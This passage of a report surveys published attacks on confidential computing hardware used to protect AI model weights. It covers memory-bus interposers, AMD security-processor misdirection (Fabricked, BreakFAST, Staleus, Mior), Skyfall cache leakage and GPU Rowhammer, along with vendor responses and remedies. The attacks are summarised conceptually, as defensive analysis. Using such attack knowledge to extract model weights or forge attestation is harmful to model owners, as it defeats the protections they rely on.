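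- **Disguising a malicious CVM.** The attacker starts a CVM with a backdoor and overwrites its measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then signs a valid report with the false measurement.

Intel offers a stronger memory protection mode, called cryptographic integrity, on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which prevents the first use but not the second. The device can also interfere with CVMs on AMD processors, but the researchers forged attestation only on Intel processors.

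The second use matters more to the owner of a model. The CPU and GPU are genuine and really connected, and no key has left the CPU, but the CVM does not contain the software described in its report. A better link between GPU and CVM would not help here, although it would have exposed the borrowed report in TEE.fail.

Neither device would work the same way on an H100, whose memory is inside the GPU package, with no slot to plug into. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is more exposed because its encrypted memory is outside the package. Buyers can ask whether it encrypts the same data differently each time and whether the GPU can detect replayed old data, since the CPUs lacked both protections.

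### Misleading AMD's security processor

The attacks described so far need physical access to the hardware. AMD's processors have also had flaws that a cloud provider's administrators could exploit remotely.

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. A security processor on the chip starts first and is AMD's root of trust. It fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what the owner may do with it. The hardware uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of confidential virtual machines (CVMs). However, the server's boot firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as hostile, supplies some of the Infinity Fabric's settings.

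Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, changed these settings so that the security processor's entries for the table never reached memory. Start-up finished normally, but the table still contained what the hypervisor had written there. The hypervisor could then read and change a CVM's memory and forge its attestation report. They tested the attack on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. It required control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware but no physical access.

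Three related attacks followed in 2026:

| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker must control | Processors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The security processor's writes disappear | Hypervisor and boot firmware | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) |
| BreakFAST | The security processor changes protected settings on the attacker's behalf | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 |
| Staleus | The security processor works with outdated memory contents | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 |
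| Mior | The writes go to a device that the attacker controls | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a plug-in device | EPYC 9135 |

All four let the host turn on debugging for a CVM that forbids it, and so read its memory. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) both report that their attacks always succeed. Neither paper's attacks need to know what the CVM is running or rely on a bug in its software.

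*Mior* (2026), the most recent of the four, redirected the security processor's table writes to a graphics card that the researchers controlled. The security processor apparently reads the table back to check it, and the card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed empty. The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a second test, the researchers copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious CVM, and AMD's security processor signed reports that described the harmless software.

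Such a report is as dangerous to a GPU customer as one forged with DDRop, because the model owner would send the decryption key to the attacker's CVM. If the owner's CVM is already running, the attacker can switch on debugging and copy the session keys.

AMD accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as within its threat model and issued advisories for both. It also acknowledged Fabricked and either released or scheduled fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives Fabricked a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The score includes harm to the integrity of customers' systems but not to their confidentiality, even though Schlüter and colleagues could read a CVM's memory. A customer who prioritizes updates by severity score might therefore postpone one that protects the secrecy of model weights.

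It is unclear whether Intel's processors have similar flaws. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying them but gave up because Intel's mechanism for checking these settings is secret and undocumented. The lack of published attacks on it is therefore only weak evidence that it is secure. Giersfeld and colleagues say the same question is open for Arm-based processors, which include the Vera CPU in NVIDIA's newest racks.

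### Data left in the CPU's cache

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, leaks a CVM's data without forging anything. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, an AMD processor may already have copied part of the CVM's saved state into its cache, the small fast memory next to the processor cores. The usual clean-up does not happen, so the hypervisor can infer the data left in the cache from the timing of instructions. According to *SKYFALL*, the method also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode, the internal code that controls how the processor carries out instructions.

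The researchers recovered a disk encryption key from a test CVM. To make this easier, they had changed the CVM's operating system to pause when the processor was using the key. A real attacker would have to stop the CVM at the right moment from outside, which the team says is possible with a known technique.

The driver's encryption of data for the GPU also runs on the CPU, so the session keys pass through the same registers. Nobody has shown that Skyfall can capture them. Skyfall is a more direct threat to the weights than the H100's metadata leaks, but getting a complete set of keys would probably take more work than switching on debugging with Mior.

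### Bit flips in GPU memory

GPU memory is also vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all from 2026, applied this to NVIDIA graphics cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstations and gaming computers. A flipped bit can corrupt a number, but if it is in the tables that determine which memory a program may use, it can also give the program access to data belonging to others.

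Error-correcting code (ECC) makes this much harder. It stores extra bits with each group of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more flips in the same group can go undetected. On some workstation cards, the owner has to turn ECC on.

The H100 and B200 have error correction and use HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked inside the GPU's package. Results from GDDR6 cards do not show that these GPUs are vulnerable, but HBM stores bits in the same basic way as GDDR6, so it may not be immune.

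Confidential mode also makes Rowhammer attacks harder, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and a confidential GPU is assigned to only one CVM at a time. An outsider would first need to get code into the customer's CVM, where there are much easier ways to steal the weights than Rowhammer. The danger is greater if a company lets several users run programs in one CVM, as in a service that runs customers' own code.

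### Security processors and firmware

A flaw in a security processor's firmware could be worse than any of these attacks, because that processor holds the chip's secrets. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a report from academic researchers that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considers this outside its threat model but began releasing fixes in December 2025.

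The published findings on accelerators are mostly bugs in code rather than attacks on finished chips. The AI-assisted search that found dozens of problems in Caliptra's firmware did not test any hardware. NVIDIA's firmware for the H100's security processors is secret, so outsiders can't search it in the same way. The flaws in management controllers, by contrast, give an attacker control of the host. If the attacker can then take over the hypervisor, that is enough to carry out BreakFAST and Staleus.

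None of the attacks above touched NVLink, which is unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted, but little tested in public, on Blackwell.

### Has anyone extracted an accelerator's own key?

Nobody appears to have publicly extracted a device identity key or attestation key from a current data-centre accelerator. TEE.fail recovered an Intel CPU's key, but used the GPU's attestation report without extracting the GPU's key. Stealing a GPU's key would have different consequences from misusing its report.

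| | Key stolen from a CPU | Key stolen from a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can fake | A CVM with any software | A GPU with any firmware |
| How the weights would leak | The owner sends them to a false CVM | A genuine CVM sends them to software that imitates a GPU |
| What else the attacker needs | A genuine GPU's report | Control of the host, to replace the real GPU |
| Effect on accelerators that authenticate each other directly | None, unless they also rely on a CVM's report | The attacker can pose as one of them |
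| Public demonstration | Yes, on Intel processors | None on current data-centre GPUs |

This record offers limited reassurance because attackers have had little reason to attempt the much harder job of opening a GPU package or finding a bug in secret firmware. They can currently get weights through the CPU with cheap equipment or, on some AMD servers, with no equipment. If future accelerators stop relying on the CPU, as the SL5 standard requires, the accelerators' own keys will become the obvious target.

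### What the vendors' replies are worth

Intel and AMD excluded TEE.fail from the attacks their products promise to prevent. Intel kept its earlier position on such attacks in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will provide no mitigations. Intel told Goodin that full memory protection would make its processors significantly more expensive to own. This argument has some merit, because Intel's older TEE for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but covered at most 512 MB, while a server needs up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also considers it impossible to fix existing CPUs with an update.

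Excluding physical attacks is harder to defend when the advertising suggests they are covered. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations that described the protection inaccurately or confusingly. NVIDIA itself claimed that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". NVIDIA's threat model does cover probes on PCIe, so Goodin's statement that all three companies exclude physical attacks is too broad. But a customer could easily conclude from NVIDIA's claim that the whole server was protected, including the CPU's memory.

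AMD applies its scope limits less strictly than its notices suggest. It fixed the security processor's firmware even though the attack was out of scope, but declined to act on another physical attack, covered in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, probably because firmware could fix only the first.

Firmware patches can fix some of these flaws, but they arrive slowly. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates its publication to April 2026. AMD had firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the complete package only in December, a month after the attack became public. Customers then have to wait for the server maker, and a dishonest provider has no reason to install the update. The verifier must therefore reject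 reports from processors with older firmware.

Each patch also fixes only one flaw. The Fabricked patch, for example, does not stop Mior. The researchers' *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* treats these attacks as a class that arises because designers built the internal network for speed rather than security. More attacks of this kind seem likely.

| Remedy | TEE.fail | DDRop | Fabricked and related attacks |
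|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Cannot change the memory encryption | Might block particular uses, but the memory would still accept old data | Fixes each flaw after its discovery |
| Revocation | Works once Intel learns which CPU's key is stolen | No stolen key to revoke | Useful only against outdated firmware |
| Guarded building | Works if the operator is honest | Works if the operator is honest and nobody tampered with the server on its way there | Little help, because no visit is necessary |
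| Accelerator that does not rely on the CPU | The attacker sees only encrypted data | The attacker can disrupt the job but not read the data | The attacker can disrupt the job but not read the data |

Revocation is least effective against the most serious attackers, who have no reason to reveal that they have stolen a key. If a stolen key is revoked, the attacker can buy another CPU and repeat the attack, because TEE.fail works on every Intel processor that supports TDX. Revoking whole processor models would stop this, but it would also shut out every honest customer who uses them.

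Guarded facilities are the most practical protection against memory devices. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now check where a machine is or accept only CPUs on a list. Secret Network, for example, admits only known participants. Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by showing which platform certificates they hold. A list of accepted CPUs is useful for an AI company that runs its own data centre.

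A company that rents its servers has less protection against physical attacks. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user has no way to verify whether a server is in a reputable facility "or an attacker's basement". A location check still depends on the provider's honesty, and it cannot rule out that someone bribes a technician or that a government orders the provider to carry out the attack.

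Reducing the accelerator's dependence on the CPU would address all three columns of the table. Graphcore's ITX gives no CPU the keys, so an attacker would gain nothing from a device on the memory bus or a forged CPU report. But ITX never became a product, and NVIDIA's GPUs will depend on the CPU even more once they can directly access a CVM's private memory. On AMD processors, the security manager that controls the keys for the PCIe link is firmware on the same security processor that Fabricked and Mior misled.
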